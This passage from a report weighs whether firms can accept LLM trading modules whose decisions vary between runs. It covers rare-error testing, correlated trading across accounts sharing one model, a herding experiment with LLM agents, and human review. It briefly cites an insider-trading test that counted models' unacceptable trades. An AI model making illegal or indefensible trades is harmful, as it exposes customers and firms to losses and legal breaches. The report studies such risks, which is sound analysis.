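Some researchers and industry bodies are wary of letting a system trade if nobody can reproduce its decisions. After the bitcoin test, Zhang and colleagues judged current models too unreliable to choose trades directly. The Federation of European Securities Exchanges (FESE, 2025) warned that unpredictable AI outputs could damage reputations, and called auditability and predictability key considerations for companies that run market infrastructure.

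The case for a strict ban on modules that vary rests on testing, debugging and fairness. A test of a varying module shows only some of what it might do. An engineer who cannot reproduce a bad trade cannot easily confirm that a fix worked. And if two customers with identical accounts and instructions get different trades, the firm has no good explanation to give the one who lost money.

The opposing argument is that human traders vary too, and firms manage them with position limits, supervision and records instead of demanding identical decisions. In one version of a laboratory experiment published in 2009, following one's own private information was always the most profitable choice, but financial professionals did so in only 46 percent of decisions. This supports the premise by showing that professionals often depart from the best choice, but it does not show how often one trader would answer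 the same question differently. The survey in which 41 percent of households changed their stated attitude to risk within two years suggests that ordinary investors are inconsistent too.

The comparison with people is imperfect. A flaw in a widely used model can affect thousands of accounts in the same minute, while one trader's flawed judgment affects one desk. But a firm can measure a module's variation far more precisely than a trader's, because it can give the module the same situation 300 times with no memory of its earlier answers.

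Whether a firm can accept unrepeatable decisions depends partly on which other trades the module might have made. If the module switches between two sound trades, the variation costs the firm little. If one run in a hundred makes a trade that nobody at the firm would defend, the average result is a poor guide to the risk. Most trading studies report average returns and agreement rates, which do not distinguish these cases.

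Rare errors are hard to rule out by testing. If a module makes no unacceptable trade in n independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. The insider-trading test ran each version of its scenario 300 times, so a version with no unacceptable trades could still have a true rate of up to about 1 percent. A firm that makes 100,000 decisions a year and tolerates at most one such trade a year would need about 300,000 trials without one.

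A deterministic module would not solve this problem, because live prompts are nearly always new and its responses to them would also be untested. Limits in code apply to both deterministic and variable modules, so the case for accepting variation depends more on those limits than on the comparison with human traders.

A firm also has to consider whether the variation will stay the same. If it measured its module in June and the provider has since replaced the model, those measurements may no longer hold in October. This is the strongest objection to hosted modules, and the firm can only partly address it with weekly checks and a software stop that works without the provider.

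The argument for accepting bounded and measured variation seems stronger when positions are small and involve no borrowed money. The argument for requiring a repeatable model is more convincing for a single trade large enough to ruin the account, although repeatability would not make such a trade safe.

### When many accounts use the same model

Variation that is a nuisance for one account can be useful across a market because it keeps accounts from all making the same trade. Suppose 1,000 accounts send the same prompt, and the model must answer BUY or SELL. If each call independently returns BUY with probability 0.6, about 600 accounts buy and 400 sell, so buyers outnumber sellers by about 200, with a standard deviation of about 31. Under greedy decoding with identical logits, all 1,000 buy. Majority voting also makes the accounts more likely to trade the same way, as the table shows.

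| Chance of BUY on one call | Net buyers: one sampled call each | Net buyers: vote of 25 calls each | Net buyers: greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 40 | about 160 | 1,000 |
| 60% | 200 | about 690 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 600 | 999 | 1,000 |

If a headline then lowers the chance of BUY from 60 to 40 percent, the sampled accounts go from 200 net buyers to 200 net sellers, and the greedy ones from 1,000 net buyers to 1,000 net sellers. Making each account more predictable can therefore make the market less stable. Sampling helps less when the model clearly prefers one action, as the last row shows.

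Real accounts hold different positions and follow different strategies, so their prompts differ. Agents in Barton and colleagues' first fleet often traded the same coin in opposite directions, but agents in the second fleet were steered towards the same few coins by the short list in every prompt.

Limits on single accounts do little about this kind of risk. Rule 15c3-5 covers a broker's total exposure as well as each customer's, but not the combined orders of customers at many brokers. The Federal Reserve's guidance recommends that banks consider the combined risk of models that share assumptions, data or methods, but this recommendation doesn't cover LLMs.

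In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2026) tested whether LLM traders follow the crowd by repeating the 2009 experiment with 32 AI agents in place of the financial professionals. They ran it at temperature 0.7 with four models from 2024 and early 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro) and averaged the results.

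In the experiment, an asset starts at a price of 50, and news makes it worth either 0 or 100. Each trader sees the earlier trades and a private signal, white for good news or blue for bad. The signal is right 70 percent of the time. Every round, all traders state what they would do after each signal, and the software picks one of them to trade and then updates the price. In the second version, there is only a 15 percent chance of any news. The market maker, who sets the price, doesn't know whether there was news, so the price reacts more slowly to trades. Informed traders do know, so following the crowd can be profitable.

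The table shows the share of decisions of each type. Herding means trading with the majority whatever the private signal shows.

| Decision | Professionals, news certain | AI, news certain | Professionals, news uncertain | AI, news uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Follow one signal, abstain on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Herd | 4.9% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% |
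| Trade against the majority whatever the signal | 8.9% | 9.4% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Never trade | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |

Hansen and Lee conclude that AI traders could reduce herding and make markets less prone to bubbles. They call decisions that follow the signal "rational", but in the second version, herding would have been more profitable in 37 percent of the AI agents' decisions.

In one such case, earlier traders had bought four times, sold once and abstained once, and the price was 62. If each of them followed a signal that is right 70 percent of the time, every purchase multiplies the odds that the asset is worth 100 by 0.7/0.3, and every sale divides them by the same amount. Starting from even odds, three more purchases than sales give

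$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^3 \approx 12.7$$

or a probability of 93 percent. A blue signal lowers the odds to about 5.4, or 84 percent, so the asset is still worth about 84 and the trader should buy at 62. (Hansen and Lee get 83, because they allow for a few traders who act at random.) Claude 3.7 Sonnet used only the signal. It valued the asset at 30 after a blue signal and chose to sell.

When the researchers changed the prompt to guide the agents towards the most profitable decisions, the agents herded in 47 percent of cases instead of none. Temperature mattered much less. The agents followed their signals in 97 percent of decisions at temperatures 0 and 0.7 and in 88 percent at temperature 1, and they never herded at any of these temperatures.

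The agents' decisions also depended on how the signals were labelled. When green meant good news and red meant bad news, the agents followed the signal in 98.5 percent of decisions. When the colours were reversed, they followed it in only 51 percent, even though the prompt explained the colours, and in 25 percent they bought on bad news and sold on good news. If many firms copied a prompt with a misleading label, their modules could make the same mistake at the same time.

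The experiment is weak evidence that LLM traders would make different trades in a real market, because each agent received its own signal and different signals lead to different trades. Agents that use the same model to read the same headline effectively receive the same signal. If 97 percent of them followed it, nearly all would trade in the same direction without any herding. Hansen and Lee mention dependence on the same few models as a separate source of correlated trading, but their experiment does not test it.

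### Medicine, compliance and lending

Variation is harder to tolerate when a decision cannot be undone, as is often true of medical treatment. In the previous section's medical test, the models rarely changed their choice between two treatments.

A stock purchase is easier to reverse. If the XYZ shares fall 2 percent by the next day and the firm sells all 20, it loses about $42 plus fees. Borrowing removes much of this advantage. At 20 times leverage, as in Claude's bitcoin trade, the firm loses its whole stake if the price falls 5 percent, possibly before anyone has looked at the position.

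Human review makes variation less risky only if reviewers see the cases that matter. In Khatchadourian's test of suspicious transactions, some models' decisions often varied between runs, and one possible decision was to dismiss the alert. If a bank's staff review only the transactions the model escalates, they catch its unnecessary warnings but miss a suspicious payment it happened to dismiss.

Requiring customers to approve trades has a similar weakness. If BUY and HOLD are both plausible, a customer will probably accept whichever one the module proposes, so approval does not reduce the variation. The customer could judge better if the software called the model five times and showed how many times it gave each answer. Manual approval of each trade, the default in Robinhood's own agents, is more useful for catching obvious errors, such as an order ten times too large.

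The total of many small decisions can be predictable, but that helps only a party exposed to all of them. Suppose a lender uses an LLM to decide on 1,000 loan applications, and 100 are so close that the model independently has a 50 percent chance of approving each. The number of approvals among those 100 has a standard deviation of only 5, so the lender's total hardly changes from run to run. But about 50 applicants would get different decisions in two runs, and each applicant gets only one decision.

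The owner of a trading account with many small positions is like the lender, because chance gains and losses largely cancel out. A customer whose module puts the whole account into one asset is more like the applicant. If a broker has 100,000 such customers, their average result may look stable even though customers with the same instructions end the year with very different results. The broker therefore needs to measure the spread of results among similar accounts as well as the average.
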